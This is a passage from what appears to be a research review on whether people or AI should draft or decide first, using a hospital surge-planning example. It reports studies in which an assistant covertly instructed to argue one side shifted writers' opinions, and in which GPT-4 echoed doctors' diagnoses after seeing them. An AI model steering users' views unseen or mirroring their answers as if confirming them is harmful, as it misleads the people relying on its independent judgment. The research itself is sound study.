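Several other experiments also link starting a draft to a stronger sense of ownership. Sharma and Mehler (2025), in *Whodunit?*, had 60 people write a professional email or a story, and varied whether the person or the AI began the draft. Those who began it themselves felt more ownership, and often felt more creative and confident, but were no more or less willing to use the tool. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) similarly reports that people felt less ownership of argumentative essays when ChatGPT was the main writer than when they were the main writer or wrote alone. They also took less pride in the essays.

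However, how much ownership people feel does not measure how much they led. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) gave 253 people AI help with either planning, drafting or revising a short essay. All three kinds of help lowered the writers' sense of ownership, drafting help the most and planning help only slightly. Yet planning is when a writer decides what the essay will argue. An AI that steers a surge plan by proposing its goals and options may therefore leave the team feeling that the plan is entirely theirs, as long as they write the sentences themselves.

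The effect was the opposite in one of the essay groups, where people wrote their own outline and then received a finished AI draft to edit. According to the online training module *Write the bad first draft yourself*, which summarises the experiment, they attributed 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas to the AI. About nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences remained after they edited it.

People's sense of ownership seems to depend on effort as well as wording. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written story when they had written a longer request for it. So even a team that has AI write the first draft can increase its sense of ownership by writing detailed instructions. Whether the team also gains more control of the plan depends on what the instructions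 contain.

*PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI tool that helps people write supportive replies to others with mental health problems. One participant felt most secure writing a reply first and then using the tool to strengthen it. Two others felt they had been cleaning up the AI's work, and one of them said it would have been better to write first and use the tool afterward. These remarks fit the experiments, but they come from only a few people and don't measure an effect.

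The strongest evidence from people at work comes from Lee and colleagues (2026), who gave 269 professionals a short writing task from their own occupations. As the same training module describes it, people who wrote a draft and then refined it with AI felt as much ownership as those who had no AI, while people who copied and pasted the AI's text felt much less. The comparison is uneven, though, because the people who copied and pasted did hardly any writing. A fairer test of whether it matters who writes first would include a group that received the AI's draft and then worked on it for as long as the others.

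### Goals that someone has to carry out

A hospital plan is of little use if the staff who have to open the extra beds don't act on it. Most experiments end when the text is finished, so they can't measure whether people act on the plan. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, followed up with their participants two weeks later.

Their preregistered experiment involved 470 American adults in early 2026. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then read a short explanation of what makes a goal specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and wrote three personal goals based on their reflections. For the other half, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three such goals from their reflections. These participants had to retype the AI's goals word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

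| Result | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Goal quality, scored by another AI (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Confidence of achieving the goals (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

As written, the AI's goals were far better, and human raters who checked 90 of them agreed. Yet people were less confident of achieving them, although the researchers had expected the higher quality to make people at least as confident. At the follow-up, people also remembered their own goals better. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities than among those with a lot. The researchers think less confident people are also the most likely to ask for help.

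The last row of the table covers the 332 people who returned. About the same number came back from each group, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the measure is generous, because people reported their own behaviour and a single concrete step counted as acting on a goal.

A bigger problem is that the AI knew very little about what these people wanted. The questions behind the reflection avoided the subject of goals, whereas people writing their own goals could draw on everything they knew about their lives. People with AI-written goals agreed much less that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 out of 7, against 6.30 for those who wrote their own). Some may have ignored a goal because it was wrong for them, and would have done so whoever had written it. Chi and colleagues attribute the loss of motivation to a weaker sense of ownership, because ownership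 scores account statistically for most of the gap in commitment. But they did not vary ownership separately from how well a goal suited the person, and someone given an unsuitable goal will presumably score low on both ownership and commitment.

Participants in the experiment also couldn't change the AI's goals, as a sensible user would. The experiment compares writing one's own goals with accepting the AI's unchanged, so it shows what is lost when people hand over the goal completely. A surge team that spent a day arguing about an AI's draft might end up nearly as committed to the plan as one that started from scratch. But the nurses who have to carry out a plan often didn't write it in either case, and authorship may matter for a personal resolution in a way that it doesn't for a duty roster.

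An AI can help with goals without writing them. Chi and colleagues describe two experiments by Schimpf and colleagues. In one, chatbots offered guidance, suggestions and feedback while people worked out their goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them. In the other, an AI coach for career goals helped people make more progress over two weeks than no support did, but no more than a written questionnaire covering the same ground. If that holds for planning, a surge team might get much of the benefit from a printed page of good questions. Every team would also get a question about home care, if the page's author had included one.

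There is also some evidence that such an assistant should not intervene while people write. Neshaei and colleagues tested MindMate, a chatbot that supports students' reflective writing, and found that students wrote better when they did not use it during the writing phase.

### Suggestions that arrive during the writing

Writing software often suggests text before the writer has finished a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied an assistant that offered a continuation whenever the writer paused for three quarters of a second. Their 1,506 American participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third had no assistant. The others used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media.

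People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant with the opposite view had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only about 12% entirely from the AI, so they were not simply accepting whatever appeared. The effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds, but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

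Their opinions also shifted, but by less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The effect sizes were d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask for people's opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. That commitment would have interfered with this experiment, but it could help a reviewer who writes first stay independent of an AI. The researchers instead asked people after the task what they had believed before it. Even these recollections had shifted, by 14% of a standard deviation, so as with Koehler and Beauregard's students, asking for an independent view afterwards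 did not produce one.

The experiment doesn't show whether people changed their minds because they read new arguments or because they wrote alongside the AI. The influence appeared from the first sentence of the posts and did not build up gradually, which the researchers take as a sign that persuasive arguments don't fully explain it. Citing work by Bhat and colleagues on the writing process, they propose that the AI's suggestions may interrupt people's own thinking and make them spend time on the AI's argument instead. People may also infer what they believe from what they have just written.

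Williams-Ceci and colleagues found, in a paper published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, that biased suggestions shown while people were writing moved their attitudes more than the same arguments read as static text. Telling people about the bias did not reduce this effect. For a surge team, this suggests that reading the AI's plan from start to finish may be safer than letting it complete the team's sentences, and that a notice about possible bias is weak protection in either case.

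Neither experiment shows how much an ordinary assistant would influence people. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong bias, and raters judged that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the chosen side. A commercial model might be less biased, or biased in a direction nobody has looked for. Opinions about social media are also easier to change than a ward manager's knowledge of how many beds she can staff, although a plan's purpose and priorities may be more like opinions than bed counts.

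### Short tasks with nothing at stake

Random assignment lets these experiments show that the order of work or the AI's role caused a difference, but only on small tasks. Maier and colleagues' first experiment took about eight minutes on average, and Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for about six minutes' work. Participants did not have to defend the results to a board or live with the consequences. Higher stakes might make people check the AI more carefully, or make them more afraid of being blamed for overruling it.

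Most participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the task. An experienced planner can write a better first page than a beginner, and so loses more by skipping it. But Maier and colleagues raise the possibility that experts judge AI output better, in which case seeing an AI's draft first would do an experienced planner less harm. They also suspect that questions could hinder people in work such as programming, where correctness matters more than originality. A surge plan needs both.

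The length of the document may matter most. These experiments typically produce an idea or a goal of about 40 words, which someone can replace in a minute. Replacing the framework of a 30-page plan means redoing the staffing figures, the triggers for opening beds and the agreements with other services, so an early choice by the AI could become harder to undo with each meeting. But many people revise a long plan, often many times, which could reduce the influence of whoever wrote first. An experiment that ends after one round of editing can't show which of these happens.

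The experiments also provide little evidence about oversight, because the researchers never planted a serious fault in the AI's work and compared how many people caught it when they wrote first and when the AI did. For a closer test, researchers could give experienced planners a realistic surge exercise and have half of the teams write a page of goals, options and risks before the AI joined in. Within each half, the AI would draft the plan for some teams and only ask questions of the others. All teams would have the same total time. If the researchers kept the AI from mentioning home care, they could count how many of the finished plans mentioned it.

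## Experiments on the range of ideas across many people

Suppose forty hospitals write surge plans independently, and each has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular home-care scheme. The chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%. Now suppose all forty copy a single AI draft, which has a 20% chance of including the scheme. Each hospital is then twice as likely to have the scheme in its plan, but there is an 80% chance that no hospital has it.

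These made-up numbers illustrate how everyone's result can improve while the group loses ideas. People using the same model get similar suggestions, whereas they would draw on different experience if they worked alone. Each hospital still does better with the AI, so none has a reason of its own to stop using it.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported an early experiment that most later work cites in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short plot idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers, and the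 least creative writers gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.9 points, and access to five raised it by 0.7. These increases are roughly a tenth of the range among the unaided stories, whose scores spanned only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

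Other researchers found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Anderson and colleagues found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT were more alike than unaided ideas. It also cites Moon and colleagues, who found that each human essay added two to eight times as much diversity to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. Moon's result is about essays GPT-4 wrote by itself, so it helps explain where the sameness comes from but doesn't measure how much of it passes to people. A meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), put the average loss of diversity with AI help at 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but it comes from only six results with 1,017 participants, and the true average could plausibly be from 0.40 to 1.33.

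### What embeddings measure and miss

Most of these researchers measure similarity much as Maier and colleagues did. They represent each text's meaning as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers usually treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

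A simplified example uses two numbers per text. If plan A is (3, 4) and plan B is (4, 3), both arrows have a length of 5, and their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Plan C, at (4, −3), has a similarity of 0 to plan A and 0.28 to plan B. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.04, 1 and 0.72. The diversity of the set is their average, 0.59.

Sets of texts with different mixes of ideas can have almost the same score on an average like this. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) divides diversity into variety (the number of kinds), balance (how evenly the texts are spread across them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). Suppose any two hospital plans are either identical or completely different. If 20 hospitals adopt one plan and 20 adopt another, two hospitals chosen at random will have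 different plans about half the time. The same is true if 28 hospitals share one plan and the other 12 each write a unique one, even though the first set contains two distinct plans and the second contains 13.

Embeddings also depend on wording, so an AI can raise the score by rephrasing a text without adding an idea. A health service can't learn from a score which option is missing, so someone still has to read the plans. Scores from different experiments aren't comparable either, because researchers use different embedding models and formulas.

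### One person in a chain of AIs

The early experiments gave people AI suggestions in one fixed way. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, instead varied which part of the work a person did. They divided story writing into six stages: planning, writing, review, revision, a second review and a second revision. A different person or a separate AI instance handled each stage and passed the result on. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model now several generations old.

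The experiment involved 333 people and 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers measured diversity by comparing the embeddings of stories written from the same prompt.

All-AI chains scored higher than all-human chains for creativity (5.10 versus 4.35) but lower for diversity (0.19 versus 0.53). For example, two AI chains working separately from the same prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. From that prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI waking to its first experiences, and another wrote about scientists who feared such an awakening.

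The researchers then put people in one role and left everything else to the AI.

| Human role | Creativity of final story | Diversity of final stories | Change in diversity after the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Between the two scores below | 0.36 | Fell by 0.04 |
| Write | Between the two scores below | 0.28 | Fell by 0.08 |
| Review | 5.33 | 0.21 | Rose slightly, as in all-AI chains |
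| Revise | 4.54 | 0.40 | Rose by 0.23 |

Human planning closed roughly half the diversity gap between all-AI and all-human chains, and most of that gain remained after five more stages of AI work. Stories that a person drafted from an AI's plan were at first almost as diverse as those planned by a person, but they lost about twice as much diversity when the AI revised them.

Li and colleagues conclude that planning is the best single role for a person because it adds diversity while keeping creativity at the AI's level. The evidence that it adds diversity is much stronger than the evidence that it maintains creativity. None of the four arrangements differed reliably from the all-AI chains in creativity, not even human revision, which had the lowest average. With about 24 chains per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of creativity from human planning too.

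The edits in the all-human and all-AI chains suggest why a plan lasts. The researchers had another AI classify each change. In human chains, about 22% of the changes removed something from the story or altered its role. In AI chains, 54% of the changes only reworded or elaborated existing material. An AI that mostly keeps what it receives will preserve a person's unusual idea. It will presumably also preserve a person's mistake, so if a surge team leaves home care out of its plan, the AI's revisions may not add it.

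Human review changed diversity very little. Reviewers could only comment, and the researchers report that revisers seldom took their advice. A hospital board with a yes-or-no form and an optional space for comments is in a similar position, except that it can refuse to sign. The reviewers were also trying to make a story more creative, so their weak influence on its content doesn't show how well they would have caught an error.

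The design favours revision because people planned or wrote only once in each chain but reviewed or revised twice, and human revisers also made the final revision. The extra turn may partly explain their higher diversity score.

GPT-4 Turbo's age probably affects the exact scores more than the ranking of the roles. A newer model might need less help from a human planner, or it might follow the human's plan more closely and preserve even more of the plan's variety. Li and colleagues also set the model to produce fairly predictable text. When they allowed more randomness, the all-AI stories became more diverse, but still less diverse than the human ones.

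### Who supplies the ideas and who finishes the text

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how the range of results across a whole population changes as more people adopt the same AI. The two tasks were to explain an odd observation, such as stars disappearing one by one, in a single sentence, and to write a story of three to five sentences using three given words. The main AI was Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2025.

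They estimated diversity at any level of adoption with this formula, where x is the share of people who use the AI:

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D(human) + x² · D(AI-assisted) + 2x(1 − x) · D(between)

The formula follows from choosing two texts at random. Both come from unaided people with probability (1 − x)², and both come from AI users with probability x². Otherwise, one is unaided and the other is AI-assisted, and D(between) is the average difference between such texts.

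Suppose the three diversity values are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.45, which are invented for illustration. If half the population uses the AI, diversity is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.45, or 0.40. If everyone uses it, diversity is 0.20. Diversity therefore falls by 0.10 when the first half of the population adopts the AI, and by another 0.20 when the second half does. A health service that checked its hospitals' plans early in the adoption of AI would see a small loss of diversity and could badly underestimate the later loss.

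Adoption can also increase diversity at first, when AI-assisted texts differ from unaided ones more than unaided texts differ from one another. If D(between) in the example were 0.60, diversity would rise to 0.52 when a fifth of people used the AI, then fall to the same 0.20 at full adoption. If only a few hospitals used AI-assisted plans, they might well widen the national range of options.

The formula assumes that people who choose to use an AI would produce the same kinds of text as people assigned to use one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by letting people choose, and between 50% and 67% accepted the AI's help. The diversity of their explanations was within 0.03 of the formula's estimate, on a scale where unaided work scores 1. The formula's estimates of quality and effort were less accurate.

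The researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Ideas | First draft | Final version | Diversity if everyone works this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI | Lowest |
| AI | AI | Human | Above the all-AI arrangement, below unaided work |
| Human | Human | AI | Above the all-AI arrangement, below unaided work |
| Human | AI | AI | Lower than when the AI supplies ideas and people write |
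| AI | Human | Human | Above unaided work for explanations, slightly below it for stories |

Diversity was generally higher when people produced the final text. Surprisingly, people who saw the AI's ideas first and then did all the writing lost little or no diversity (last row). Doshi and Hauser's writers also saw AI ideas first, but their stories became more alike. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4 gave them a three-sentence plot, whereas Nguyen and colleagues told their AI to suggest phrases of three to five words, which left writers more to invent.

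That row is also a reason not to judge who led by how varied the texts are. The AI supplied options, which is part of leading, but the finished texts were still about as varied as unaided work.

Embedding scores are hard to interpret, so Nguyen and colleagues checked theirs against human judgment. Three people sorted sets of 20 explanations, grouping those that expressed much the same hypothesis. The check used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and a mixture of ten other models.

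| How people produced the explanations | Different hypotheses among 20 | Diversity score (unaided = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Copied GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Wrote from GPT-5.4's ideas | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| Copied the mixture of models | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| Wrote from the mixture's ideas | 8.5 | 1.05 |

The scores and the human counts agree closely. An older measure of diversity, which counts distinct pairs of words, matched the human judgments much less well. The check covered only two questions, so the small differences between the higher rows may mean little, but the drop from seven or eight hypotheses to about two is hard to dismiss.

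### Planning first or finishing last

The two experiments seem to have opposite implications for a surge team. Li and colleagues recommend that people write the plan, while Nguyen and colleagues found more diversity when people finished the text.

The two experiments largely agree about the final stage. In Li and colleagues' experiment, too, diversity was highest when people did the revising, at 0.40 against 0.36 when people did the planning, although a gap that size could be chance. Both experiments also suggest a drawback to having people revise last. Stories that people revised last had the lowest average creativity in one experiment, and in the other, quality was higher when the AI polished a person's draft than when a person edited the AI's.

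The studies disagree about how much a human idea contributes to diversity when the AI does everything else. It contributed a lot in Li and colleagues' experiment and less in Nguyen and colleagues'. The length of the human contribution may explain much of this difference. Li and colleagues required plans of at least 60 words, which could determine the characters and central conflict of a story not much longer than that. A few brief ideas leave far more for the AI to fill in. Similarly, the ten-word ideas that the AI rewrote in Maier and colleagues' first experiment were the least diverse of the five groups.

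Few teams will rewrite a document as long as a surge plan in the week before sign-off, so having people write a substantial plan first is probably the more realistic way to keep the range of ideas wide. However, neither experiment tested such a document, and story writers, unlike planners, don't have to consider whether their ideas are feasible.

### Editing and rewards for originality

People in these experiments had little reason to write something different from what others wrote. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason to do so in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The researchers also told half the participants that bonuses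 would go to the most original work, and the other half that bonuses would depend on technical quality.

Most people who had the AI asked it for a complete draft, and those drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. People then edited the drafts, asked for new versions or wrote their own text, which removed much of the similarity. The table shows what share of the first AI drafts' extra similarity, compared with unaided work, remained after these changes. The figures come from one widely used embedding model, and each has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

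| Task | Reward for quality | Reward for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | 32% | 20% |
| Product pitch | 68% | 19% |

The originality reward clearly reduced the AI's homogenising effect on the pitches. Its effect on the stories was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Even for the pitches, the size of the reduction depended on the measure. The reward offset about 74% of the homogenising effect when measured with the embedding model in the table, but only 8%, with a very wide margin of error, when measured with a model meant to capture style. Jo and Raghavan had chosen seven embedding models in advance to avoid relying on any one of them. Across the two experiments, AI-assisted pieces were reliably more similar to one another than unaided pieces in 19 of 28 comparisons.

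People seeking originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. In the pitch experiment, the typical participant took 67% of the final wording from the AI when rewarded for originality, compared with 87% when rewarded for quality. Story writers who wanted to be original spent up to 50% more time on their requests to the AI, with little benefit. The researchers think most of the recovered diversity came from people's own editing. Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

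The story experiment also offers some evidence on whether thinking before using AI is enough to keep ideas varied. Everyone had up to five minutes to outline a story before the AI became available, yet the AI-assisted stories were still more alike than the unaided ones on most embedding measures. The pitch writers had no such period and, when rewarded for quality, kept about twice as much of the AI's sameness. The outline may have helped, but a pitch is also shorter and has to include facts about the product, which leaves less room to vary. A surge plan has similar constraints, because every hospital must address the same national targets.

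Rewarding originality slightly lowered the texts' technical quality, as scored by another AI. But weaker writing doesn't fully explain the extra diversity, because pitches with the same quality score were still more varied when originality was rewarded. A health service could try something similar by asking each hospital to include one measure that isn't in the national template. Hospitals might contribute useful local knowledge, or they might invent a measure that nobody intends to carry out.

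### Using several different models

If the sameness comes from everyone using one model, using several might reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with five models from different developers. They also told the models to approach the task from the perspective of a persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast living in Washington, D.C.

When people copied the output, the mixture raised diversity by 44% of the unaided level for explanations and 46% for stories. More than half of each gain came from the personas rather than the additional models. When people wrote the text themselves from the AI's ideas, their texts were already more varied, so the mixture made little difference, lowering diversity by 2% for explanations and raising it by 8% for stories.

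Personas helped less in Li and colleagues' story experiment, where GPT-4 Turbo with varied personas still produced less diverse stories than people did. Variety among models also doesn't guarantee variety among users. If every hospital picked the same popular assistant, or a supplier built the same persona into its product for all of them, the hospitals would again be using one source. And a persona that makes a model's surge plan unusual doesn't give the model knowledge of the local wards.

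### When variety is worth having

A moderate range of ideas can work better than the widest one. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had players search for a hidden word and scored each guess by how close it was in meaning. Every new player saw the best guess so far. People who played a whole game alone tried the widest range of words, with 86% of their guesses unique, but they did worse than groups of people who passed on their best guesses. Groups made up only of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least variety, with 37% of guesses unique, and the lowest scores. Mixed groups of people and AIs scored highest, with 58% of guesses unique.

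When a second AI model, GPT-5.1, replaced the people, the groups scored higher than Gemini alone but showed no more variety, and they still scored well below the mixed human-AI groups. The researchers attribute the mixed groups' advantage to people continuing to try new areas while the AI searched thoroughly around the best guess. On this account, variety helped because players could recognise a good guess and build on it.

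Surge planners don't get a score after every attempt, and may wait until spring to learn whether a scheme worked, if they can tell at all. Variety across hospitals is most useful if someone compares the results and shares the ideas that worked. Otherwise, the home-care scheme in the opening example would help only the hospital that thought of it, because the other 39 would never hear about it.

Variety also limits the damage from a shared mistake. If forty plans all underestimate the same kind of demand, every hospital runs short of beds in the same week and has none to lend. If their assumptions differ, some plans will be wrong in any given winter, but probably not all. This benefit doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which plan is best.

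Other parts of a plan should be the same everywhere. Ambulance crews need a handover procedure that works at every hospital, and managers can't compare pressure across a region if each hospital defines a full ward differently. Li and colleagues similarly expect quality and consistency to matter more than diversity in programming. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, also finds a case for AI help when an organisation mainly wants to raise the average quality of routine creative work.

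Li and colleagues quantified this choice for their stories by varying the weights given to diversity and creativity. Human review was the best role when diversity had less than about 20% of the weight, human planning was best between 20% and 50%, and human revision was best above that. These thresholds apply only to those stories, but a surge team could make the same kind of decision for each section of its plan. It could let the AI draft the handover procedure from the national standard, and have several staff members each write a page on how to keep patients out of hospital before anyone sees an AI's version.

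## Trials in which experts decide before or after the AI

Most people in the writing experiments had no special knowledge of the task. Doctors and other specialists have years of practice, which might protect them from a wrong suggestion or make them too confident to accept a right one. Several trials have asked specialists to judge real or realistic cases with an AI's help, and some varied whether the expert or the AI answered first. Diagnosis differs from planning, but doctors usually also have to decide what to do next, and failing to consider a diagnosis does much the same damage as leaving an option out of a surge plan.

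### Veterinary radiologists and an X-ray tool

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. An image-reading AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's results and could revise.

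| Result | AI shown with the X-ray | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a colleague's opinion on a finding they saw but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

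The two rows that separate right from wrong AI results cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the "correct" answer was a majority vote of other radiologists. Overall agreement was high in both groups partly because most of the 33 findings are absent from any one X-ray.

The clearest evidence that the flags themselves influenced radiologists comes from findings scored close to the 60% cut-off. A score of 58% means almost the same as one of 62%, but only the second produced a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. In the human-first group, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Most of the difference between the groups came from minor findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often.

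Experts who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about 2 points less accurate when the AI was right and about 4 points more accurate when it was wrong. As with the bed-forecast alarm, answering independently helped only when the AI failed. The AI was wrong about only 6% of findings, and it would have to be wrong about more than a third for answering first to be more accurate overall.

Radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's view when they disagreed with the AI, which is less encouraging for oversight. For critical findings that they saw and the AI had not flagged, the rates were 9% in the human-first group and 22% in the other group. These figures are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that committing to an answer can make people both more independent of the AI and less inclined to tell anyone when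 they disagree with it. A hospital could require a second opinion for every disagreement, but in this study that would have meant between three and four queries per X-ray, so a workable rule would have to be limited to critical findings.

The study was small, and five of the 24 radiologists due to take part did not finish, which left uneven groups. The researchers also accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual, counting a result as significant if chance would produce it up to 10% of the time. Recognising a shadow on an X-ray is very different from planning, and this AI gave scores without reasons.

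### Seventy doctors and six written cases

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to planning and to the AI systems people now use. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom instructions, and the sessions ran from December 2024 to January 2025.

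The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave the case to the AI and could use its analysis from the start. The 43 in the human-first group wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. After reading its response, they had to keep or revise each answer. In both groups, the AI could produce a table that set the doctor's diagnoses beside its own and criticised each one. Pairs of doctors graded the 254 completed cases without knowing which group each case came from.

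| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors, human-first | 82% |
| Doctors, AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of human-first work to about 8 points in favour of AI-first work. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't show that the order is unimportant. But it makes a large advantage for human-first work unlikely, at least on cases like these.

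The 75% score comes from the human-first group's first answers. Those doctors looked at every case twice, and no group took a second look without the AI, so some of their seven-point improvement may come from reconsidering the case rather than from the AI.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. This is the part of the task most like planning, but the evidence is weaker than for the main comparison. This was one of several secondary results, and the statistical test treated each doctor's cases as unrelated, which tends to make a difference look more certain than it is. If the advantage is real, the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 was better than the doctors at these cases, so the group that relied on it more did better. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which group would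 have noticed a bad recommendation.

Unlike the radiologists, the human-first doctors were quite willing to change their minds. The AI raised their actionable score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They may have been more willing because GPT-4 gave arguments and commented on their own lists, whereas the X-ray tool gave only scores. They also had only a handful of answers to reconsider, while the radiologists had 33.

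Doctors in the human-first group took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When six doctors who had not followed the instructions were excluded, all of them from that group, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically reliable. That is a small addition to a case that takes more than ten minutes, but staff in a busy clinic would notice it.

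In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors saw the same cases but did not do significantly better with an ordinary version of the AI. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their structured design. Experience may also have contributed, because 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which physicians who used a diagnostic AI while still reasoning did about as well as those who used it afterwards, and sometimes better. Specialists who saw the AI's output after making their own diagnosis corrected between 35% and 47% of their mistakes, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

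### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that the doctors also seemed to influence GPT-4. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently, but in the human-first group it often came up with the doctor's own ideas.

To check this, Everett and colleagues randomly sampled 58 cases, half from each group. They counted how often the AI's list of five diagnoses included all three that a doctor had given. For the AI-first cases, they used answers that human-first doctors had given to the same case and that the AI had never seen. This shows how much the lists would overlap if the doctors' answers had not influenced the AI.

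| The AI's list included all of the doctor's | AI had not seen the answers | AI had seen the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

A doctor who gets back all three of her own diagnoses may take this as independent confirmation, even though she has shaped the AI's list. Koehler and Beauregard's students made a similar mistake when they counted their estimates as support for the advice that had shaped them. The repeated diagnoses also take up three of the five places on the AI's list, leaving two for possibilities she has missed.

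The same thing could happen to a surge plan. Suppose a team forgets home care, and an AI that hasn't seen the plan would mention it 80% of the time. If pasting in the plan makes the AI repeat the team's own options half the time, the chance that it mentions home care falls to 40%, so the team loses half the value of the check even though it was right to write first.

Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to complete its analysis before considering the doctor's answers. This instruction was unreliable because a language model produces its text from everything in the conversation, which already included those answers. It is safer to give the AI only the case, save its answer unread, and compare the two answers after the doctor has finished. This adds little time because the AI needs only seconds. Having the person decide first therefore protects both judgments only if the AI also works without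 seeing the person's answer.

The sample is weak evidence for how often this happens. The researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the transcripts, and the 58 cases came from only two of the six patient descriptions. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether two diagnoses meant the same thing. The difference, 14 of 29 cases against 1 of 29, is too large to plausibly be chance, but two descriptions may not represent the rest. The overlap also does not show harm, because the diagnoses that the AI repeated may have been good. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models might do this less. Still, separating the answers takes so little effort that even weak evidence justifies it.

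### Counting tumour cells against the clock

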